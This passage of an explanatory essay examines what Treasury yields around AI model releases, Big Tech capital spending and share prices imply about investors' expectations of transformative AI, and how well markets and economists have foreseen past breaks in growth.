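The 2025 and 2026 versions differ mostly in emphasis. The September 2025 version already concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI appeared to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. It also interpreted the falls in yields as signs of lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version keeps that interpretation as one possibility, but gives much more space to models in which good news about AI lowers yields through inequality, saving by the rich or safer government debt. Other economists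 had proposed these explanations after reading earlier drafts.

The estimated effect per release also fell by about half between the two versions, from 0.208 to 0.098 percentage points, though the versions use different bonds, windows and releases.

### Yields rise when the weights are public

Most of the models in these studies are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, modify and run it. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the event study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models.

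Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open-weight releases. The difference between the two was highly significant, although the rise on its own was less certain, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.08. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

This makes it hard to explain the falls as a simple response to better AI, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Investors may care about who will profit from AI. Open models might spread the gains more widely, or lead many more firms to borrow and invest in AI. Open and closed releases might also have coincided by chance with different kinds of economic news.

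Open-weight models are usually less capable and more often Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither difference explained the result. Yields also didn't respond differently depending on whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, perhaps partly because of mixing open and closed models. When Björkegren separated releases by both model type and the direction of the forecast change, yields seemed to fall most around closed releases that brought the forecasts forward, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

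Other kinds of AI news have also moved yields in both directions:

- Economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, studied 14 bond issues by large technology companies. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on the days of the announcements than on other days.
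- On 15 October 2026 the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points during what Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, described as an AI scare, even though two inflation reports that came in higher than expected should have raised it.

A fall in yields can therefore follow bad news about AI as well as good.

### Few events and crowded windows

Thirty releases provide less information than thirty separate experiments would, because their windows overlap. Each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so an average day in 2025 falls inside almost four windows. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all came out within a week in November 2025. Andrews and Farboodi's regression adds up the effects of overlapping releases, but it assumes that every release in a group affects yields in the same way. Releases surely differ, so the regression can attribute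 the effect of one to another.

Long windows also include other news that affects yields. xAI, Anthropic and Google released models on 3 November, 21 November and 6 December 2023, respectively. Over November and December, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a percentage point as inflation eased and the Federal Reserve signaled that it would cut rates. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 also lowered yields, and GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days later.

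To check for such problems, Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates. The falls in yields around good-news releases remained, although dropping some sets of two or three dates made the falls statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. When they drew their random dates from Fed meetings, inflation reports and other scheduled events, the falls still stood out at long maturities. These checks make it unlikely that one or two unlucky dates produced the result, but they do less to rule out that many releases happened to coincide with falling yields over a few months.

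Another reason for doubt is that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders do see models early, as METR did when it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public. But for advance knowledge to explain the fall, investors would have needed to learn about the typical model two or three weeks ahead.

In the September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, yields moved by ordinary amounts around model releases, and only the direction of the moves was unusual. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger moves than usual, up for some models and down for others, which should have happened if investors learned a lot from releases. Small effects in a consistent direction could produce the pattern they found, and so could a coincidence of timing.

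### Why a change does not reveal the level

Even a perfectly measured yield response could not show whether investors put the chance of transformative AI before 2036 above or below 10%. Suppose one group of investors lowers the annual probability of an extreme outcome from 2.0% to 1.9%, and another lowers it from 0.2% to 0.1%. Real yields fall by about 0.1 percentage points in both cases, but the first group still puts the chance over a decade at 17% to 18%, while the second puts it at only 1%.

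Because a probability cannot fall below zero, investors who lower the annual probability by 0.098 points must have started with at least a 1% chance per decade. That would show that investors were not ignoring extreme outcomes entirely, but only if the fall in yields came from this change in belief and not from expected growth, inequality or government finances.

The size of a response is no better a guide to how likely investors think transformative AI is. Suppose that a new model is evidence for transformative AI with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. An investor who thought the chance was 50% would raise that estimate to 52.4%, but investors who thought it was 1% or 99% would both raise theirs by only about 0.1 percentage points.

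## What do AI investment and share prices imply about expected growth?

Technology companies are betting on AI far more visibly than bond investors are. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports from company filings that five companies more than doubled their yearly spending on buildings, chips and other equipment between 2022 and 2025. The table adds the companies' guidance from October 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

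| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The 2027 figures and Oracle's 2026 figure come from Wachter and Wachter. No company had given formal guidance for 2027 when they wrote, but *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that several banks also expect AI spending to reach $1 trillion that year. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leave out SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026.

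By Wachter and Wachter's earlier and slightly lower forecast, the five companies' spending in 2026 equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. (Some of the money goes abroad, so the comparison is approximate.)

### From spending to a productivity boom

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, and her brother Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, ask what managers must believe for this spending to make sense. A company should keep adding data centers until the last one earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return investors require. The Wachters put depreciation at 25% a year, because servers last about four years, and the required return at 15%. So $100 of AI capital has to earn about $40 a year.

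In the model, the amount of capital that can earn this much rises in proportion to productivity, so if AI capital becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much of it. Productivity here covers anything that makes a data center more profitable, so it can rise without better technology, for example when there are more customers.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. With wear of 25%, the companies must then have owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend a total of $2,452 billion. If productivity is multiplied by x at the start, this money has to cover a year's wear on the old capital, the expansion from $620 billion to x times that amount, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

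2,452 = 155 + 620 × (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × x

This gives an x of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter wrote in slides from May 2026 that if managers are wrong about a gain of that size, the spending is "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

If every $100 of capital must earn $40 a year, the larger stock of about $1.7 trillion must earn roughly $670 billion a year, up from $250 billion before the boom. A different required return would change these amounts but not the factor of 2.7, because the required return limits how much capital companies want both before and after the boom.

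The estimate of 2.7 is rough. Companies are doing most of the spending in 2026 and 2027, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than the formula assumes. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between 3.4 and 5.0. But if companies are partly preparing for later breakthroughs, the boom that has already happened could be smaller. Also, 44% of the $2,452 billion is estimated spending for 2027, which companies can still cut.

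### How much growth does this imply?

In the model, AI's share of output rises from about 3% to 8%, which makes GDP about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. That is less than 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, but about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares it to the information technology boom of the 1990s.

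She also calls the estimate too low, because it leaves out gains to other companies that use AI. But it could be too high, because the model counts all the extra output of the AI sector as new, when some of it will replace things that people now buy from other companies.

Wachter and Wachter get their more dramatic numbers by assuming further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

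| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed chance | Total addition to GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 6.8% |

The spending data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, rather than deriving it from company spending. The paper is therefore not evidence of a 25% chance of a singularity.

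Its singularity is also milder than the name suggests. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, GDP would grow by about 20% in 2030, when the last boom arrives, and much more slowly afterwards. Growth would reach Nordhaus's threshold for about a year but would never reach 30%.

Some AI executives expect more growth than their companies' spending implies. Wachter and Wachter treat a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as equivalent to adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Those workers would produce $52 trillion a year, 22 times the AI sector's 2027 output in their model. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, but that would mean growth of only 12% to 15% a year, about half the rate that the economic definition of transformative AI requires.

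### Why share prices are hard to read

Chow and colleagues favor interest rates over share prices as a measure of what investors expect from AI, for several reasons. Extinction would make shares worthless, so investors who expected both a boom and a serious risk of extinction might pay no more for them than they do now. Shareholders also might not receive the profits from transformative AI, because a government could take over the company that built it, and some laboratories might promise to give away profits above a certain level.

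The company that gains most from AI might also be one whose shares the public cannot buy. This objection is weaker now that SpaceX is publicly traded than it was in 2023, but the eventual winners may not exist yet. Acadian's *AI and the stock market* cites research by Jay Ritter, who found that fast economic growth does not generally benefit existing shareholders, because much of the gain goes to new firms. AI can also hurt established firms. Acadian notes that shares in the companies Goldman Sachs considers most at risk from AI, such as payroll and IT services firms, have lost half their value since 2021.

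Even if existing shareholders received their full share of the growth, prices might not rise. Suppose dividends grow in line with the economy, and growth is 30% a year for ten years instead of 2%. The dividend in year ten is then about eleven times as large as it would have been, but an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become so rich. The result depends on γ:

- With γ = 0.5, each dollar loses about 70% of its value, so the larger dividend is worth 3.4 times as much to investors today.
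- With γ = 1, each dollar is worth one eleventh as much, and the two effects cancel.
- With γ = 2, each dollar is worth less than 1% as much, so the dividend is worth only one eleventh of what it would have been without the boom.

Faster growth therefore raises average share prices if γ is below one and lowers them if γ is above one. Chow and colleagues state this rule backwards in one sentence, but their example, with a γ of 10, is right. Economists disagree about which case is realistic. The blog post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* cites John Cochrane's view that faster growth lowers prices, but Chow and colleagues estimate γ at 0.53, which implies that faster growth raises them.

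A commenter on the same post suggested comparing chip makers' share prices with the whole market. This is an improvement because higher interest rates and extinction risk reduce both, so their effects largely cancel out. But chip makers' shares would also outperform the market if investors expected the companies to earn high profits in an economy that grows by 3% a year.

Wachter and Wachter estimate long-run growth from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of the share price. If investors require a return of about 8% a year (a thirty-year real yield of 2.7% plus an assumed 5% for the risk of owning shares), dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. If the allowance for risk is 3%, the implied growth rate falls below 5%. Counting share buybacks as well as dividends lowers it further. These are also growth rates for dividends,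 which can grow faster than GDP for many years if profits take a larger share of income.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares to insure themselves against AI making them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a typical household facing a small yearly chance of an AI singularity. If it happens, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. The share it loses goes to the owners of private AI companies, whose stock the household cannot buy.

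The household can buy publicly traded AI shares, whose dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level in a singularity. The singularity also makes the household poorer, so with Chen's γ of 4, a dollar becomes worth 3.2 times as much to it. AI shares therefore insure the household against a singularity. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no risk of extinction, they cost 26.5 times their dividends, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Without the displacement, the same equations value AI shares only about 4% above other shares.

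A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is almost 10% over a decade, and a 0.1% yearly chance is about 1%. Relative to dividends, AI shares are twice as expensive as others at the higher chance but only 1.1 times as expensive at the lower one. Share prices thus seem much more useful than bond yields for telling a 10% chance from a 1% chance. But this works only if we already know how much a singularity would raise dividends and how much it would hurt the household. Ordinary optimism about AI profits would also make AI shares more expensive relative to others. The model also doesn't come close to matching the overall level of share prices, since the S&P 500 costs about 94 times its dividends.

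(Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. His preface lists several errors, including a flawed proof about when households would want to block AI, but that proof plays no part in the price calculations.)

### Boom or bubble?

All of this assumes that managers and investors know what they are doing. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the paper assumes the spending is rational and does not show that it is. Companies might also spend too much because each hopes to win the whole market. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Each company's investment would still need a large boom to be worthwhile, but if most of the companies lose, much of the capital will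 be wasted and GDP will gain less.

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026; a different Chen) reviewed the evidence in May on whether AI is a bubble. They define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify, and conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They find the most bubble-like pricing among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects. The large public suppliers are sounder in their view because these companies already have high revenue and margins. Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centers.

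Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it comes mostly from other technology companies' capital spending. It shows that these companies are buying chips, not that their customers will pay enough to justify the purchases. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about this spending.

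An AI market crash would not show how important AI will be. Americans eventually abandoned about 63% of their peak railroad mileage, but mostly decades after the construction boom. US income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Telecommunications companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, but people use it now.

### Do data centers and bonds tell different stories?

The spending boom is consistent with the bond market. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year would raise real interest rates by 0.4 to 0.8 points if γ is between 0.5 and 1. The ten-year real yield has risen by more than that since 2022, though the companies' borrowing may explain part of the rise.

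Investors could even expect much faster growth without demanding much higher yields if they expect it to come in rare jumps. Wachter and Wachter consider an economy in which AI produces nearly everything and there is a 4% chance of another boom each year. Expected consumption growth is then about 3.7 percentage points higher than without AI, but the safe real rate is only half a point higher, because people value bonds as insurance against the boom not coming. Wachter and Wachter set γ to 1 and give people a separate, stronger aversion to risk. The extra return that shares must offer over bonds to compensate for the uncertainty is about three points higher than without AI.

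Low bond yields are even easier to reconcile with Chen's model, in which a household fears being left behind. The assumptions that double the price of AI shares in that model also lower the one-year real interest rate by about two percentage points, much as workers' fears do in Maresca's 2026 model. Expensive AI shares and unremarkable interest rates can therefore occur together because investors hope AI will be a good business, see a small chance of something much larger, or fear being left behind.

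Spending on chips also depends mostly on what managers expect in the next few years. If equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value each year, only about 13% of the value of a 2026 purchase is left by 2033. A manager who puts the chance of transformative AI in 2033 at 1% could therefore reasonably order about as many chips today as one who puts it at 20%.

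## Would investors who expected transformative AI move the price of bonds?

Bond yields reflect investors' expectations about AI only if those who expect a transformation trade on that belief. Those expectations are evidence about what will happen only if the investors who set the price have judged the question well. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish base both assumptions on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that an asset's price already reflects all public information. If a bond were clearly too expensive, traders would sell it until selling was no longer profitable.

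Chow and colleagues stress that an efficient price can still be wrong. It is only the best available guess, because nobody can tell from public information whether it is too high or too low.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues estimated how much money traders could make from US Treasuries alone if bond investors were underrating transformative AI:

1. Privately held Treasuries had an average duration of about four years, meaning that their price falls by about 4% when interest rates rise by one percentage point.
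2. If rates rose by three points, as in the main simulation, these bonds would lose about 12% of their value.
3. Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, so the loss would be $2.04 trillion.
4. Bonds with more than ten years left accounted for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. If only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues rounded down to $1 trillion.

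The three-point rise in rates comes from a forecast that implies a 28% chance of transformative AI before 2036. In the simulation where that chance is closest to 10%, rates rise by 1.1 points, and the same calculation gives about $0.4 trillion. The duration rule also exaggerates large losses. Chow and colleagues use it to predict that a fund with a duration of twenty years would lose 60% if rates rose by three points, but the true figure is about 45%. No trader could collect the whole sum, because each sale would push the price closer to its correct level. Still, a few hundred billion dollars would give hedge funds plenty of reason to look into the question.

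### A bet that pays when money is useless

Critics reply that the winnings would come too late. Suppose an investor is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 and bets on higher interest rates. If rates stay low until then, the investor will be dead, or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. To profit sooner, the investor needs somebody else to push rates up first. But that person would have the same problem with less time left, and so would each investor after them, so nobody has a motive to start.

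On this view, an investor who expects transformative AI should spend more now, but one person's spending cannot move interest rates. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion a year would reduce saving by about 0.003%. To reduce it by 1%, 30 million people would each have to spend an extra $10,000. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin, in *Basil Halperin*, that he pays only enough into his retirement account to get his employer's matching contribution, but that is too small a change to affect bond yields. If the critics are right, interest rates reflect what well-off savers as a group expect, and the best-informed investors have no special influence.

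The backward reasoning fails if other people change their minds while money is still useful. If savers become convinced in 2031 that transformative AI is four years away, interest rates will jump, and an investor who bet in 2026 that rates would rise will have four years to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues argue that the bet is hopeless only if AI both kills everyone overnight and takes investors by surprise.

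They also point out that people can profit from borrowing even if no one else changes their mind. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 for that year at no interest expects to repay $5 on average. But banks limit how much a person can borrow and charge more interest than the government pays, so this borrowing would also hardly affect the bond market.

Investors can therefore profit from betting against bonds, contrary to the critics' claim, though the critics are right that the profit depends on when other people notice the danger. An investor who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2035, but expects savers to ignore the danger until 2034, has little reason to bet against bonds today.

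Carl Shulman, a researcher who also invests on the basis of AI forecasts, disagreed with the critics for another reason. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it by buying AI shares, which offered better returns than bets on interest rates. They also liked cheap thirty-year mortgages. They thought property might still matter after transformative AI, for instance because governments that wanted investment in AI would promise to protect investors' gains. The critic he was answering agreed, and explained that the argument applied only to Chow and colleagues' scenario, in which people end up either dead or so rich that more money wouldn't matter to them.

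From talking to investors and reading their statements, Shulman concluded that most of the money in the market belonged to people who did not expect transformative AI soon. Those who did were too few to set the price even of chip companies, let alone of government bonds. If he is right, Chow and colleagues read investors' beliefs correctly but overestimate their value as evidence, because the people who have studied AI most closely hardly affect bond prices.

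### Whose beliefs set the price?

In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (September 2025), Halperin said that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling. He thought this trader was probably better informed than the average person, since people with strong views often have good reasons for them. But he told Benzell and Fradkin that theory predicts prices reflect something like an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by willingness to take risks.

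The difference matters a great deal for small probabilities. Suppose that people with 5% of the wealth have studied AI carefully and give transformative AI a 50% chance before 2036, while everyone else gives it 1%. The average weighted by wealth is about 3.5%. An economist who could read this average perfectly from bond prices would still learn mostly what the people with the other 95% of the wealth think.

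A commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay doubted that most traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Prices combine traders' thinking, the commenter argued, so if traders have not thought about how AI would affect interest rates, prices contain no information about it. Others found this hard to believe, because the arguments were public and many people at the trading firm Jane Street read the forums where they appeared. But another commenter noted that Jane Street does not make years-long bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

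Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debate with Halperin inspired the original essay, has since started such a hedge fund. Halperin said it had reportedly reached $1.5 billion by September 2025. Aschenbrenner has cited the essay and expects rates to rise, but his fund is worth less than 0.01% of the Treasury market. Halperin thought the ideas were spreading quickly through finance but had not yet spread fully.

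### Being right too early

Even a rich and well-informed investor may be unable to wait long enough for others to change their minds. Suppose an investor with $2 million sells short $10 million of thirty-year bonds that yield 5%. The investor borrows the bonds, sells them, and promises to return them later, ideally after the price has fallen. The investor owes the lender 5% interest and earns 4% on the cash from the sale, so waiting costs $100,000 a year. If yields reach 8% after eight years, the bonds lose about 31% of their value, and the investor makes about $2.3 million after subtracting the $800,000 cost of waiting.

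Suppose that a recession lowers yields to 4% in the third year. The bonds rise about 16% in price, so the investor has lost $1.9 million, including the cost of waiting. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand for more money as security. An investor who can't pay has to buy back the bonds at the higher price and loses almost everything, even though the forecast comes true five years later. Yields often fall this much, as they did in 2011.

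The investor could survive the recession by shorting only $2 million of bonds. But then, even if the bet succeeded, it would earn only about two percentage points a year more than cash, which would attract few investors who could buy AI shares instead. Economists call obstacles like these limits to arbitrage, and Halperin accepts that they are worse for bets that take longer to pay off.

His example is betting on American presidential elections, where people with no chance of winning can have noticeable odds four years ahead. Suppose such a person's price implies a 3% chance. Someone who knows better can pay 97 cents for a contract that returns a dollar in four years, but that earns less than 1% a year, which is less than a savings account would pay. The mistake therefore lasts until the election gets closer. An error of three percentage points would not matter much for judging whether transformative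 AI is nearly certain, but it matters a lot for telling a 5% chance from a 10% chance.

### How well do markets foresee unprecedented events?

The impressive examples mostly involve facts that somebody already knew. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier, Morton Thiokol, before any official finding. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian, of the RAND Corporation, worked out from share prices which metal the United States had used in its hydrogen bomb, and RAND suppressed his paper. Chow and colleagues report that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461% while other producers' shares were flat. Halperin also mentions a study by Suresh Naidu and colleagues in which companies that stood to gain from CIA-backed coups had unusually high share returns beforehand, apparently because of leaks.

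A leak from an AI laboratory might move prices in the same way, but the date of transformative AI can't leak if nobody knows it. The traders in these examples also did not have to wait a decade to be proved right.

The pandemic is a more ambiguous case. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. In the discussion of Chow and colleagues' essay, one participant called the late reaction a clear failure, since people on the same forum had been warning about the virus since January. Another replied that the crash began just as several countries outside China started to report ten or more new cases a day. In mid-January, only one entrant in a forecasting tournament had thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill over 10,000 people. Investors were at most a few weeks late, which would matter little for a forecast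 about 2036. But the pandemic may have been easier to anticipate than transformative AI, because pandemics had happened before and new evidence about this one arrived every day.

Investors did worse at anticipating the First World War. The historian Niall Ferguson found that the prices of the great powers' bonds hardly reacted to the danger until late July 1914, days before the war began.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is probably the closest parallel to extinction risk. Burdekin and Siklos, whose study Chow and colleagues cite, examined daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Since the war did not happen, we can't say whose estimate was closer. Steady prices would also be poor evidence that investors were calm, because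 selling shares doesn't help someone who expects to die. However, another study found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. This suggests that investors did take the risk into account when they could protect themselves by moving money between companies.

None of these cases shows how well investors can foresee an unprecedented event ten years ahead. The research Chow and colleagues would like to see includes tests of long-range market forecasts.

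### Testing the market and the model together

Such a test would be hard to interpret. To judge whether a price is right, an economist needs a model of what it should have been. If the actual price differs from the model's prediction, either the price or the model could be wrong. Eugene Fama described this difficulty in 1970, and economists call it the joint-hypothesis problem.

If transformative AI arrived in 2035 after a decade of ordinary real interest rates, yields alone could not show whether investors had failed to see it coming or had seen it coming and bought safe bonds because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Maresca's 2026 model describes the second case. In the abstract posted at Marginal Revolution, Maresca advised caution about using long-term yields to infer what investors expect.

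The same problem affects the evidence for market efficiency. Chow and colleagues count the correlation between real rates and later economic growth as evidence that the market is efficient, but it supports market efficiency and the model only in combination.

Asking investors directly avoids part of the problem. Halperin reported in September 2025 that investment banks and consultancies had on average barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts, although some individual forecasters were much more optimistic. This agrees with what Shulman heard. It is therefore fairly likely that most investors did not expect transformative AI, whichever model of interest rates is correct. Whether they had good reasons depends partly on how well economic forecasters have anticipated past breaks in growth.

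### How Halperin reads the evidence now

Halperin still defends the argument, but in 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute that he was "substantially more bullish" about transformative AI than markets were, and that he had moved much of his research from monetary policy to AI. He found interest rates most useful as evidence against very short timelines, such as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario of explosive AI progress within a few years. He also thought the method had been more valuable before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were studying the question. He expected rates to rise well before transformative AI arrived, and said they might already have started to.

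In March 2026, he told the Mercatus Center that markets were not predicting explosive growth within five years, ten years, or perhaps even twenty. He told Benzell and Fradkin that the argument was a "sanity check" and declined to convert interest rates into probabilities. His own forecast relied much more on research about AI. He gave a 10% or 15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030 and a 50% to 80% chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. He assigned the remaining probability to its arriving later or never.

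These numbers are rough, and "really crazy" is not precisely defined. But taken at face value, they imply a chance of transformative AI before 2036 above 10%, even though Halperin helped devise the interest-rate argument and thinks markets are good at forecasting.

He also said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real rates rose by another percentage point. The ten-year rate was then about 1.8%, and by mid-November 2026 it was 2.92%.

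## How well have economists foreseen breaks in economic growth?

A structural break is a lasting change in the average growth rate of an economic series. American output per hour has had three breaks since the Second World War, with growth slowing after 1973, speeding up after 1995 and slowing again after about 2005. Each changed the average by less than two percentage points, far less than a growth explosion would. But economists had decades of data and strong reasons to get the trend right.

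*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compiles forecasts from around the first two breaks, using yearly estimates by the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), along with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For the third break, *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh, 2007) estimates the trend two years after growth had slowed.

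| Break | Trend that forecasters expected | Average growth that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown after 1973 | 2.8% (Council of Economic Advisers, 1971) | 1.4% |
| Acceleration after 1995 | 1.3% (CBO, early 1995) | 3.0% |
| Slowdown after 2005 | about 2.25% (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) | 1.4% |

In the first two cases, forecasters expected almost exactly the average of the period that was ending.

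### How long recognition took

The Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, taking about six years to recognize the full size of the slowdown. Economists took nearly as long to recognize the acceleration of the 1990s. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose from 1.6% in 1995 to 1.7% in 1999, then jumped to 2.4% in 2000.

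The delay was partly due to poor data. In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth in 1996 at only 0.7%. Two years later, the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5%. Economists who followed the published statistics closely would therefore have concluded in 1997 that productivity was slowing, even though the internet boom had already begun.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces how forecasters changed their minds:

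new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 1.5% and productivity grows by 3% in a year, the new estimate is about 1.7%. At that rate, forecasters close half the gap between the old and new trends after about six years, and 90% of it after nineteen. This caution was reasonable, because growth in a typical year differed from its average by about as much as the trend had shifted. Even with data up to 2003, a standard test for a single break in nonfarm productivity growth found only weak evidence of one, with a p-value of about 10%.

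Economists' slowness to recognize a break in growth matters mainly early in an acceleration, when growth might rise from 2% to 3% and they could reasonably mistake the increase for a few good years.

Investors have to separate the trend from the noise in the same way, which affects bond prices. In Edge and colleagues' model, long-term real interest rates jump when everyone immediately recognises faster productivity growth. When people learn at the pace of the rule, rates rise only gradually, as they did in the late 1990s. If investors learned about AI mainly from productivity figures, interest rates would therefore give little advance warning of faster growth.

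Economists were slower still to notice the slowdown after 2005, partly because the financial crisis gave them another explanation for weak growth. The CBO's 2014 projection of how much the economy could produce in 2017 was about 7% lower than its 2007 projection. The CBO attributed most of the cut to trends that had started before the recession. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that several economists had thought the technology boom was the start of permanently faster growth. It infers that trend growth changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

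### The stationary state

The classical economists lived through the beginning of the largest break in recorded growth and expected growth to end. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that as the population grew, farmers would have to cultivate worse land, so food would become more expensive. Employers would then have to pay higher wages to keep their workers fed, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. Economists called the result the stationary state. In 1848 John Stuart Mill still thought it unavoidable in the long run. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons warned that the rising cost of coal would soon hold Britain back.

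British income per person roughly doubled between 1850 and the First World War. Ricardo and Mill knew that better machines and farming methods could postpone the stationary state, but they did not expect improvements to keep outpacing the growing scarcity of land. Their pessimism fitted the evidence they had. For centuries, larger populations had tended to make people poorer, and income per person was growing by well under 1% a year when Ricardo wrote. He had no national accounts to consult, though they might not have helped him much.

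Ricardo's mistake is the nearest precedent for using past growth to dismiss a technological transformation, and he made it when steam engines were already in use. But it is only one case, and the transformation he missed took generations.

Economists made a similar mistake shortly before the postwar boom. In 1938 Alvin Hansen argued that the United States faced lasting stagnation because its population was growing more slowly and it had no new territory to settle. Within ten years, the country entered the fastest quarter century of productivity growth in modern statistics.

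### Miracles that economists missed or extended too far

Other countries offer many more breaks to study, because growth in poor countries can speed up or slow down far more than in the United States. Economists have often guessed wrong about which countries would grow. William Easterly and Ross Levine recount in *Africa's Growth Tragedy* (1997) that a leading textbook of the 1960s rated Africa's prospects above East Asia's. Andrew Kamarck, who led the World Bank's economics department, listed seven African countries that could grow by 7% a year or more. From 1965 to 1990, income per person did not grow on average in Africa, while in East Asia it grew by more than 5% a year.

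Economists have also expected fast growth to last longer than it did. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Paul Samuelson projected that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. In the 1980 edition he moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers examined such extrapolations in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). They found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, with a correlation usually around 0.1 to 0.3. Periods of growth above 6% a year lasted a median of nine years, and afterwards growth typically fell to about 2%, close to the world average. Pritchett and Summers therefore expected China to slow sharply. China's growth did slow, from more than 7% in 2014 to about 5% a decade later, but it did not fall to the world average.

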